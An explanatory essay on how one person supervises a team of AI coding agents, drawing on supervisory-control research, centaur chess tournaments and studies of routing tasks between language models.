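# How one person can oversee a team of AI agents

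## What does a person do when overseeing a team of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. When a program fails, a chatbot can explain why, but an agent can also edit the program's files, run it to see whether the change worked, and try something else if it didn't. An agent team is several agents working at the same time for one person, on separate tasks or on parts of one task.

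The supervisor is the person who assigns the work, watches it, steps in when necessary, and accepts or rejects the results. Some teams also have an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among the other agents and reports to the supervisor. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers this arrangement as an experimental feature. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a "team lead" assigns tasks and combines the findings, but the supervisor can still message any agent directly.

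Overseeing agents means noticing and correcting what they do wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) explains why agents need oversight in terms of what people delegate to them. A driver who relies on an airbag delegates an action, and engineers decided in advance how the airbag would perform it. A person who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgment about how to reach that goal. The agent can depart from what the person wanted when it turns the goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions.

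### A developer with three agents

A developer who maintains the code of an online shop might start three agents one morning. The developer asks the feature agent to add discount codes to the checkout and the bug agent to fix the sales tax, which comes out a cent too high on some orders. The test agent's job is to write tests, short programs that run the checkout and compare its output with the right answer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer in much the same position, and people who work this way often run three agents.

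Within the hour, the feature agent stops to ask whether a customer may use two codes on one order, and it does no more work until somebody answers.

The bug agent reports that it has finished. It changed the code to add up the tax on all the items before rounding, instead of rounding the tax on each item first. The checkout now shows the right total, and every existing test passes. But the shop's refund code contains its own copy of the old calculation, and the agent never opened that file. Some customers who return an order will now get back a cent more than they paid.

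Meanwhile the feature agent and the bug agent have both been editing the file that computes the order total. If they share one copy of the code, whichever saves last may wipe out the other's changes.

### The five jobs of a supervisor

Engineers studied people in roughly this position decades before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, worked on supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that directly controls a machine or process, such as an aircraft or a power plant. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five jobs: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. All five carry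 over to language-model agents, with some changes.

Planning originally meant deciding what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop. With an agent team, much of it concerns how the tasks affect one another. Long and colleagues call this work "coordination", which includes splitting up a job, finding out which tasks need the results of others, and deciding which agent may change which files. The developer in the example skipped this work. Discount codes and sales tax both affect the order total, so one agent could have done the two tasks in turn. A common remedy is to give each agent a separate working copy of the code, which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends for sessions that run at the same time. Separate copies keep agents from overwriting each other's changes, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the two versions of the order total.

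A person overseeing agents instructs them in ordinary language, which is easier than programming but far less exact. Passi and Singh divide the job into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets which folders an agent may open, which outside services it may contact and which actions need permission. Guidance supplies background, corrects the agent's plan or breaks a large task into smaller ones. It is hard to know how much guidance to give. The instruction "Fix the tax rounding" leaves the bug agent to find every place where the shop computes tax. Listing those places would have covered the refund code, but the developer would have had to do much of the agent's work to write the list.

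A person supervising an agent mostly monitors its trace, the written record of its plans, actions and stated reasons, whereas a power plant operator largely watches instruments and makes small adjustments. Nobody reads the whole trace, so supervisors look out for events that need their attention. Long and colleagues name four: an agent finishes, asks for clarification, runs into an error, or takes much longer than expected. The feature agent's question is one of these events. Nothing alerts the supervisor to the bug agent's mistake, because a report of completion looks the same whether the work is right or wrong.

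Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* lists six jobs, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The addition suits work with agents well, because a developer who notices that a refund is a cent too high still has to find out whether the cause is the new discount codes, the tax fix or something older.

Intervening means interrupting the automatic process to switch tasks or deal with an emergency. With agents, it ranges from answering a question to undoing changes or taking over the task. Most current tools make intervening easy by including some kind of stop button, but knowing when to press it is harder. Passi and Singh argue that intervention also depends on knowing what the agent can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having enough control to change its course. In their view, builders of agents tend to provide the button but neglect to help people understand what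 the agent can do and see what it is doing.

Finally, the supervisor learns from experience how to improve the next plan. A human assistant who had trouble with the refund code once would remember it, but an agent may not. A new member of a Claude Code team loads the project's written instructions but not the lead's earlier conversation with the supervisor, so the supervisor has to either add a lesson to the instructions or remember it. The supervisor also builds a mental model of what each agent can and cannot do, and uses it to make the next round of assignments.

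The supervisor's jobs happen on different timescales. In Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the planning only over long periods. A supervisor with three agents has three of these cycles running at once, each at a different stage. The developer may need to answer one agent's question and review another's work while still planning what the third should do next. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that "the human supervisor cannot simultaneously be aware of all events" in such a system. An orchestrator can take over some of the planning and instructing, but it puts another agent between the supervisor and the work.

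### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can approve each step before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt if needed, or review the finished work. Approving and watching correspond roughly to the older terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists these with a third traditional model, "human in command", which concerns authority over the use of a system as a whole more than any particular moment in its operation.

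Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to requiring a person's approval for each step. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent may read files freely but stops to ask before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. Each request takes a few seconds to answer. The bigger problem is that the supervisor doesn't control when the requests come, and so can never quite leave. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the drawback of the cautious setting, since nobody can start a large task and walk away. With three agents, the requests also arrive mixed together, each about a different piece of work.

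To answer an approval request well, the supervisor has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what the next action might set off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even a careful approver sees only what the request contains. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves a general plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The bug agent's plan, "add the amounts first, then round once", was correct but incomplete.

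When the supervisor only watches, the agents no longer wait. Work goes faster, but a supervisor who is briefly inattentive can miss the chance to step in. The supervisor therefore has to pay steady attention for the whole run, even though most of it requires no action, and watching one agent leaves less attention for the other two. Passi and Singh consider watching harder than reviewing, because the person has just as much material to interpret and must do so while the agent is still acting.

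A supervisor who reviews finished work can choose when to do it. The review takes one block of attention at the end, and a more thorough review takes more. A glance at the result takes little time but can mislead. Passi and Singh report a case from a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of a single fly instead, and by chance the answer fell within the permitted margin. Only checking how the agent had worked revealed the error. The bug agent's mistake would be hard to find even that way, because the agent failed to change the refund file, so a list of changed lines leaves that file out. Review also comes too late to prevent actions that can't be undone.

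*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* centrally argues that how closely to involve the supervisor is a decision separate from the agent's capability. The essay ranks the user's possible roles from most to least involved as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It points out that a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple task.

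In practice, supervisors mix degrees of oversight. One Claude Code setting lets the agent edit files without asking, leaving the edits for later review, but still requires permission for many other commands. Another, auto mode, has a second AI model check the agent's actions, and Anthropic now makes it the default on several of its plans. Many users of those plans therefore start out not approving each step, without having chosen to.

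### Better results and the prevention of harm

A supervisor may want to improve the agents' results, and so look for whatever makes the finished product worse than it could be. They may also want to prevent harm, which means looking for damage to people, data, money or property, however good the product is.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes a broad sense of "oversight", which covers many kinds of collaboration between people and AI, from a narrower one, which covers only reducing risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the narrower sense. They define oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of "sufficiently mitigating risks", and they judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Efficiency may be a secondary goal. They also distinguish the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it. In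 a hospital, one doctor might read scans with the help of an AI tool while a senior colleague audits the diagnoses.

The developer with three agents works without a senior colleague. Mitchell and colleagues observe that someone who runs an agent has to pursue their own goal with it while guarding against its errors. These roles can conflict. Near a deadline, for example, the developer would like the permission requests to stop but, as overseer, ought to read them.

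Suppose the test agent writes excellent tests, and each one starts by emptying the orders table so that it runs from a known state. This is normal on a practice copy of the database, but if the agent is connected to the live database, the first run deletes the shop's real orders. If the developer reviewed the tests that evening, they would find nothing to improve, and the orders would already be gone. Giving all three agents access only to a practice copy would have prevented the deletion without the developer reading any code, but it would not have caught the refund error.

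Improving agents' work and preventing serious harm differ in other ways too. Ordinary work regularly shows whether results are good, so a supervisor gets practice at judging them. Serious harm may be rare, so months of good results are little evidence that the supervisor would have caught it. The developer answers for a late or clumsy feature, while customers bear part of the loss if their data disappears. To improve an agent's work, the supervisor has to know or notice something the agent missed, but to stop an agent from touching the live database, it can be enough to know that the database is off limits and have the authority to refuse.

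The aims overlap. A refund that is a cent too high is a flaw in the product, but a hundred thousand such refunds cost the shop a thousand dollars. Gaube and colleagues also blur the line between the aims. Their most demanding form of effective oversight is a partnership in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which is a standard for results. Some activities involve only one of the aims. A person who plays chess in partnership with a chess program cares only about results, since a bad move loses a game and injures nobody.

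## What did teams of people and chess engines show?

People have played chess with the help of chess programs, called engines, since the late 1990s. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a year later Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help. A team of one person and one or more engines, in which the person chooses the moves, became known as a centaur. Chess is convenient for studying such teams because every game has a clear result and we know how strong the person and the engine each are when playing alone.

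Kasparov played his first match of this kind in León, Spain, in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster (the highest title in chess). According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, they played six games. Each player had an hour per game, and they could look up past games in a database only in the third and fourth. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed this change to the engines, which could work out the consequences of any move the players considered. This meant that neither man had to fear a blunder, and Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation.

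Ten games are too few to show how much difference the computers made. Hartston (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called the match "rather pointless". Even at face value, the score measures only the gap between the two players, which the engines seem to have narrowed. No engine played alone in León, so nobody could tell whether either man played better with his computer than it would have played by itself.

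### The first freestyle tournament

Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments on Playchess, an internet server run by the chess-software company ChessBase. The German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* organized them, hence the name PAL/CSS. Entrants could use any help they liked, including engines, databases, friends and grandmasters, or leave an engine to play by itself.

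The favorites in 2005 were two versions of Hydra, a machine that PAL itself was developing. One had 16 processors and played without human help, while the other had 32 and some human help. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the 16-processor version finished 24th in the main event and the 32-processor version 16th. But later that month the 32-processor machine beat Britain's top grandmaster, Michael Adams, by 5.5–0.5, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005). Hydra's team said that the larger version had been put into use two days before the start, without full testing.

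In the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament, six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only unaided engine among the eight lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a slower computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was "a GM armed with a computer".

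Four days later the remaining quarter-finalist, an anonymous team called ZackS, won the tournament and $10,000. It had already finished a full point ahead in both the qualifier and the main event, and there were rumors that Kasparov was behind it. In the final ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had help from a strong human colleague, by 2.5–1.5. The team turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton was rated 1685. Zackary Stephen was rated 1398 according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), though the winners gave his rating as 1381.

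These are Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player rated A should score, per game against a player rated B, an average of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Kosyrev, whom ZackS beat in the semi-final, was rated 2542. Without computers, Cramton could have expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against him. That estimate is rough because American and international ratings differ somewhat, but no plausible correction would make the two players close in strength.

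### How the amateurs chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and usually ran a different engine on each. They consulted Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 most.

They did much of their work before the game, preparing openings (the first phase of play) and searching a database for what each opponent usually played. Stephen, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, had run more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess. In the third game of the final, they chose an opening he had tested there hundreds of times. After sixteen moves, they had more time on their clock than at the start, because they were still following their preparation and each move added 15 seconds.

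Once Stephen and Cramton had to think, they first picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on agreement among the engines. Stephen then explored some lines of play while Cramton explored others. When either found a strong continuation, both looked at it and compared the engines' evaluations.

That comparison required them to know the engines well. They listed as one of their main strengths "extensive knowledge of each chess engine used", including how it evaluated particular types of position. This knowledge could help them decide which engine's evaluation to trust when Shredder and Fritz disagreed.

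They also claimed to get past the "horizon effect", which they considered the major weakness of most engines. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, so a danger just beyond that limit doesn't affect its evaluation. A person who suspects the danger can play the line forward and have the engine search again from there.

Sometimes they overruled the engines. On move 23 of that third game, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair saw that Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his center pawns, and they moved their queen to a square that would make him misplace his own queen before advancing them. They played the pawn move one turn later and won.

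The method worked less well in very complicated positions, where an hour per game was too little time to analyze everything. The team nearly lost a game in the quarter-final for this reason. In the next game they had a promising position, but they argued about how to continue and missed the best move.

A developer with several AI agents could use a similar method, for instance by giving two agents the same problem and checking most closely where their answers differ. But the chess players had an easier job, because each engine scored every move it considered and the only harm in exploring a bad line on a computer was lost time.

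### What one surprising winner can prove

Kasparov thought the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' faster hardware. He concluded that, in general, a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, "superior to a strong human + machine + inferior process".

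The June 2005 result showed that a centaur without a grandmaster could beat centaurs that had one. But one tournament is weak evidence for Kasparov's lesson, which is a claim about what usually happens and why. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so one game decided the title.

The tournament also can't show how much the winners' process mattered, because they had other advantages. Their prepared openings and thousands of engine games are better described as knowledge than as process. Anonymity may have helped too, since they could look up Dobrov's past games and he could not look up theirs. Most of the leading teams would not tell ChessBase how they worked, and Kasparov seems to have inferred the grandmasters' "inferior process" from the fact that they lost.

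ZackS's later record is more informative. In July 2007, Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who reported on the tournaments and played in them, published a list of freestyle ratings in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). These work like Elo ratings but count only freestyle games. ZackS was rated 2616 after 65 games, which may include those from 2005. The team had scored 57.7% against opponents with an average rating of 2562. The grandmasters Tony Kosten and Petr Hába, who also had computers, were both rated 2560.

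So the amateurs could compete with grandmasters under these rules, but they were not the best. ZackS ranked 33rd of the 118 entrants with at least 15 games. By the same formula, it would have scored only a third of the points on average against Rajlich, the strongest team with a long record. It came 54th out of 112 in the qualifier for the sixth tournament.

Surprise winners were also fairly common in freestyle chess. Only one team won twice in the eight tournaments, and ChessBase reported that no former champion reached the final of the last tournament. When the leading teams are close in strength and play only a few games, winning is weak evidence that a team's method is the best.

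### Did centaurs beat engines playing alone?

Kasparov wrote that teams of people and machines had "dominated even the strongest computers" in 2005. His description leaves out the larger Hydra, which failed even with human help. The results of later tournaments were less clear-cut.

A team called Zor_Champ won the second tournament, in April 2006, using the chess machine Hydra. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) described the team as "driven by" Hydra, which leaves open how much the people contributed. The second and third places offer a better comparison because both entries used the engine Rybka. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka and held the title just below grandmaster, came second playing with it, and Rybka came third playing alone.

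Players in that tournament had only 45 minutes each plus five seconds per move, and four of the eight finalists were unaided engines. For the third tournament, the organizers planned to return to an hour plus 15 seconds per move so that people working with computers could contribute more. How much a person added therefore depended partly on how long they had to think.

In the sixth tournament, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. Mission Control, an entry consisting of the engine Rybka running on 32 processors without human help, won the qualifier with 6.5 points out of 8. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists five of the ten qualifiers as engine-only players. Rajlich won the final three weeks later, working with Rybka and his wife Iweta, also a titled player, and Mission Control came sixth.

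One game from that final shows the horizon effect. Mission Control's opponent, a centaur called Flyingfatman, steered the game into a fashionable opening and then played a relatively new move, which took the engine out of its prepared replies. Flyingfatman analyzed the position and found an attack that depended on a sacrifice several moves later. According to Nickel, the engine's search didn't reach the sacrifice until two or three more moves had been played, when it was too late to avoid. Mission Control's operator resigned on move 26.

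The change between the qualifier and the final fits a pattern Nickel noticed across the tournaments. Centaurs did best in finals where everyone played everyone, because they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare for each one. In the qualifier, they learned who they would face shortly before each round. An unaided engine can also benefit from a good opening book written by its operator, but it cannot identify between rounds which opening a particular opponent is vulnerable to.

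Wins for centaurs and engines are hard to count separately because entrants switched between the two. Nickel lists Flyingfatman as an engine-only qualifier, but it played only six rounds that way before switching to play as a centaur. Klosterfrau counted as a centaur and shared second place in the final, but its human player took part in only two of the nine games.

For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves rather than who won. He ran the engine Stockfish 4 over games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and from engine-only events of the same years. An earlier version of the analysis used Rybka 3, which could have made the freestyle teams' moves look better than they were, because many of the teams had also used Rybka. Stockfish 4 came out in 2013, and only an ancestor of it existed during the tournaments.

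Regan ranked about 850 freestyle performances together with an equal number of engine-only ones. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top places. Ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, freestyle performances took 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, which is how far below its own choice Stockfish rated the move played, they took just under half of the top places.

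These measures can give different results, since a player who chooses the second of two equally good moves misses a match without making an error. The freestyle entrants chose more of the moves that a later engine would choose, but they did not clearly make smaller mistakes. Time may explain part of this, because the engine-only performances with the smallest errors came largely from a series of matches in which engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had 45 to 90 minutes plus 5 to 30 seconds per move. Regan's freestyle group also includes all the entrants, even engines that played alone, so its results only approximate how centaurs play.

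By 2014 engines were much stronger, and Nickel directed a 30-player tournament in which centaurs (people working with engines) played against unaided engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had taken 53.5 points from 96 games against the unaided engines, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. They had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of those games. Weighting both colors equally lowers their share of the points from 56% to about 54%, a lead of some 30 rating points. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, a split of wins at least this favorable to the centaurs would still have occurred about one time in twenty. One private engine on very fast hardware scored evenly against the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

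When asked whether centaurs had been better than engines in 2005–2008, Nickel answered "yes, but...". The evidence supports that answer. Centaurs had an advantage when they had time to analyze and knew whom they would play, but it was far smaller than "dominated" suggests.

### Who was good at working with engines?

Kasparov also suggested that chess strength matters less than the way a person works with the machine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*. In 2017 they collected the games from every official centaur and engine tournament held until then, and identified 112 players who belonged to the international chess federation. They then added those players' ordinary tournament games since 2000.

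This made it possible to compare the same players in three formats. In conventional events, people play without help, and in centaur events, they may consult an engine at any time. In engine events, the engine makes all the moves, but a person still selects it, adjusts its settings and builds the database of openings it uses.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
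| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each player's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| What a higher Elo rating predicted | More wins, fewer losses | Slightly fewer losses | Nothing detectable |
| What a better record with engines predicted | – | More wins | Fewer losses |

In conventional games, an extra 183 rating points made a player about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the risk of losing by only about two percentage points. Engine strength didn't predict results either. The best engines were free or cost about $60, so most players could use similar ones.

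Players with a stronger earlier record in the same kind of event did better. A record stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference, raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing in engine events by about eight. Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as a separate skill of working with engines. That skill was unrelated to ordinary chess strength in centaur events and perhaps slightly negatively related to it in engine events.

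Predicting results from earlier results risks some circularity, so the study tried another measure, the number of different engines a player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This agrees with what Cramton and Stephen said about knowing each engine, though it could also mean that keener players try more engines.

Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 people who won centaur or engine tournaments in their data. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1994, well below master level. The eight winners without background information may have been different.

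None of this shows that chess knowledge was useless. All 112 players belonged to the chess federation, so we can't tell from the data how a complete beginner would have done with the same engines. Many strong players also stopped playing in centaur events, where the average rating fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Their departure could have hidden an advantage that grandmasters once had, but Krakowski and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the centaur analysis on the years 2005 to 2008 alone.

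The evidence from engine events is thinner, with only 122 games. Accounting for the engine's rating reduced the sample to 74 games, and the effect of a player's record was then no longer statistically significant.

Krakowski and colleagues looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but couldn't find one, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. Their results make it likely that some people are reliably better than others at working with engines, but they don't show how much of this separate skill comes from a good procedure, such as dividing the candidate moves, and how much comes from knowing a particular engine's habits or preparing better openings.

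Frequent draws limited what the skill could achieve, whatever it consists of. Engines removed most of the bad moves that decide games between people, and with them most of the chances for a better player to win. Fewer than one game in four in engine events had a winner.

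## How much is there to gain from knowing which agent is better at what?

Cramton and Stephen counted their knowledge of each engine among their main strengths in freestyle chess. Similarly, a supervisor may know that one AI agent is good at adding features and another at fixing bugs. A team member has a relative advantage in the kinds of task or single decisions where it does better than another member. How much a supervisor can gain from knowing these advantages depends on the agents' success rates.

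Suppose agent a succeeds on a share p(a, t) of the tasks of type t, and tasks of that type make up a share w(t) of all the work. A supervisor who knows these rates can give each type to the agent that does it best. Otherwise, the sensible choice is to give everything to the agent with the best overall record. The gain from assigning work by type is the difference between the two results:

gain = Σₜ w(t) · maxₐ p(a, t) − maxₐ Σₜ w(t) · p(a, t)

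When all types are equally common, this is the average over task types of the best agent's success rate, minus the best single agent's overall average. For example, a developer might have equal numbers of features to add, bugs to fix and tests to write, and two agents with these success rates:

| | Features | Bug fixes | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Agent B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
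| Better agent for each type | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Either agent alone would succeed on 70% of the tasks. If A added the features, B fixed the bugs and either one wrote the tests, they would succeed on 80%. The team would then have synergy, meaning it does better than its best member would alone. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of work. If nine tasks in ten were features, A alone would succeed on 87%, and assigning the tasks correctly would add only 1.5 percentage points.

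Suppose the developer gets access to agent C, which succeeds on 95% of tasks of every type. C is the best choice for features, bug fixes and tests, so assigning tasks by type gains nothing. But C still fails on one task in twenty, and A or B may succeed on some of those. If the three agents' failures were unrelated, at least one of A and B would succeed on 92% of the tasks that C fails, and someone who always knew which agent to trust could reach 99.6%. If A and B fail on every task that C fails, they add nothing. The developer can't tell which case applies from success rates by type.

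An oracle is an imaginary manager that always picks an agent that will succeed, if there is one. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) prove in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the gain from anything a manager can know before the work starts, such as a task's type or exact wording, is somewhere between zero and the oracle's full gain. A real manager may therefore gain little even when an oracle would gain a lot.

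### Choosing between two chess players

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) measured how much real managers can gain by choosing between two players at every move. The researchers built simulated centaurs from two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia learned to imitate human players, and the version they used plays like a strong amateur rated 1900. Leela learned only by playing against itself, and people often find its style alien. In the main experiment, the two were nearly equal in strength, and both chose their moves without searching ahead.

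In each position, Maia and Leela both suggested a move. If they suggested the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a manager chose between the two. The manager couldn't play a move of its own, so the team could outscore its better player only if the manager chose well. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish. Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela alone 0.35. A team whose manager chose at random scored between the two.

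The "expert" manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which rated both suggested moves and picked the better one. The team scored 0.48 with the manager at its shallowest search setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein then let the manager search much more deeply, but the team never scored above 0.50. At the deepest setting, the same engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself.

Another manager was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess and learned only which player to trust. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers had the game played out twice, once from each suggested move, and used the results to train the network. During the test games, the network received the position but not the suggested moves. It scored 0.54, significantly more than the expert.

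The oracle played out the rest of the game after each suggested move, with the stronger of the two players facing an exact copy of the opponent, and picked whichever move led to the better result. It scored 0.80. A perfect oracle might score higher, since this one tried only one continuation per move.

The expert at its best gained about 70 Elo points over Maia alone, the trained manager about 100 and the oracle about 310, all by choosing between two mediocre players. But the oracle's score exaggerates what a manager could gain by knowing the players well, because the oracle also knew exactly how the opponent would reply.

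### Why more expertise soon stopped helping

The expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a sacrifice that wins only if five precise moves follow, even though neither Maia nor Leela would find them. A deeper search makes the expert better at judging what a strong player could do with the position, which helps little when weaker players have to continue. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse of knowledge", an economics term for experts' difficulty in allowing for what others don't know. They offer it as the probable explanation but did not test it separately.

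An earlier experiment supports this. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess programs with a version of Maia that imitates weak players. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult each other. One strong program took into account who might make the next two moves. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, though the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Putting Maia in the strong partner's place gave no such advantage, so being weaker than Leela was not enough by itself.

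Shoresh and Loewenstein also examined how the trained manager weighted the squares of the board, to see whether it had become a chess expert itself. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others, so it had learned something about chess. But it gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's and Leela's likely moves. It seems to have learned which player did better in which kind of position without predicting either one's moves. Such weights are only indirect evidence of how a network decides.

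The manager had learned real differences in the players' relative strengths, but no simple rule like "trust Maia in the endgame" captured them. It was only slightly more likely to trust Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer moves available. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced the manager with a simple weighted sum of such features, the sum always picked the same player. A large neural network given the same features did achieve synergy, with a score of 0.47. A supervisor who thinks in terms of task types could miss advantages of this kind.

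### When one player was much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, always paired with the same Maia. They made the opponent stronger too, so that Leela alone scored about half the points each time.

When the difference in strength was smallest, both practical managers still improved on Leela alone. The expert did better than the trained manager this time, so the study doesn't establish that knowing the players always matters more than knowing the game. With the two larger differences, neither manager achieved synergy, but the oracle did, even in the most unequal team.

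Maia could therefore still contribute, but only in a few decisions that mattered a great deal. The oracle seldom chose the weaker player's move, and such rare cases are hard for a practical manager to find. Suppose the weaker player has the better move in one disagreement out of fifty. A manager that recognizes nine in ten of these cases, but also mistakes one in ten of the other disagreements for them, will be wrong about five times out of six when it trusts the weaker player. It would do better to trust the stronger player every time.

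The experiment used Maia in place of live people, and Maia matches the moves people play only a little over half the time. It covered a single game, with players that never changed or learned. The manager was trained for one pair of players and one opponent, whereas a supervisor's agents change with every new release. A supervisor can also do more than choose between two suggestions, such as asking an agent to explain its plan or try again. Finally, the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn whom to trust as the neural network did.

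### Assigning questions to language models

Many companies use programs called routers to choose which language model answers each question, often to save money. A router does only one part of a supervisor's job, but it is easy to test because researchers can give every question to every model and see how each choice would have turned out.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) applies essentially the formula above to 14 recent models. The models answered 294 questions of seven types, including mathematics, coding and extracting information from documents, in English, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice and got credit only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right. Choosing the best model for each type raised this to 266, and an oracle would have reached 274. Choosing by type therefore achieved 21 of the 29 additional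 correct answers possible with an oracle.

The figure of 21 is probably too high. Lee chose the best model for each type using the same questions that measured the gain. There were only 42 questions per type, so some of the winners were probably lucky. Seven of the leading models were also within nine questions of each other, and when Lee reran the test with the same settings, about 5% of the models' answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

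When questions were assigned to models by type, eight still went to a model that got them wrong while another model got them right. Seven of those eight were coding questions. "Coding" may be too broad a type for a developer, since fixing a tax calculation and designing a database require different skills.

Other groups of models offer smaller gains. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), picking the best model and prompting style for each of four benchmarks gives a score of 79.6%, against 77.6% for the best single choice used on all four. Comparing two studies from the company Sakana AI shows what happens when the same models can give longer answers. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) each describe training a small model to manage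 the same seven larger ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xu and colleagues limited the length of the models' answers in their main tests, while Nielsen and colleagues compared their manager with each model's best recorded scores without such limits.

Applying the formula to the published scores, with each benchmark as a task type, gives these gains:

| Models and tasks | Best single model | Best model for each type | Gain in percentage points |
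|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: 14 models, seven task types | 83.3% | 90.5% | 7.1 |
| Xu and colleagues: short answers, four benchmarks | 66.0% | 69.1% | 3.1 |
| Nielsen and colleagues: no length limit, same four benchmarks | 79.4% | 79.4% | 0 |

When answers had to be short, GPT-5 was best at two of the benchmarks and Gemini at the other two. Without that limit, GPT-5 was best at all four, much like agent C. Nielsen and colleagues also used three more benchmarks, and Gemini did better on two of them. Including these brings the gain across all seven to one point. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different test conditions.

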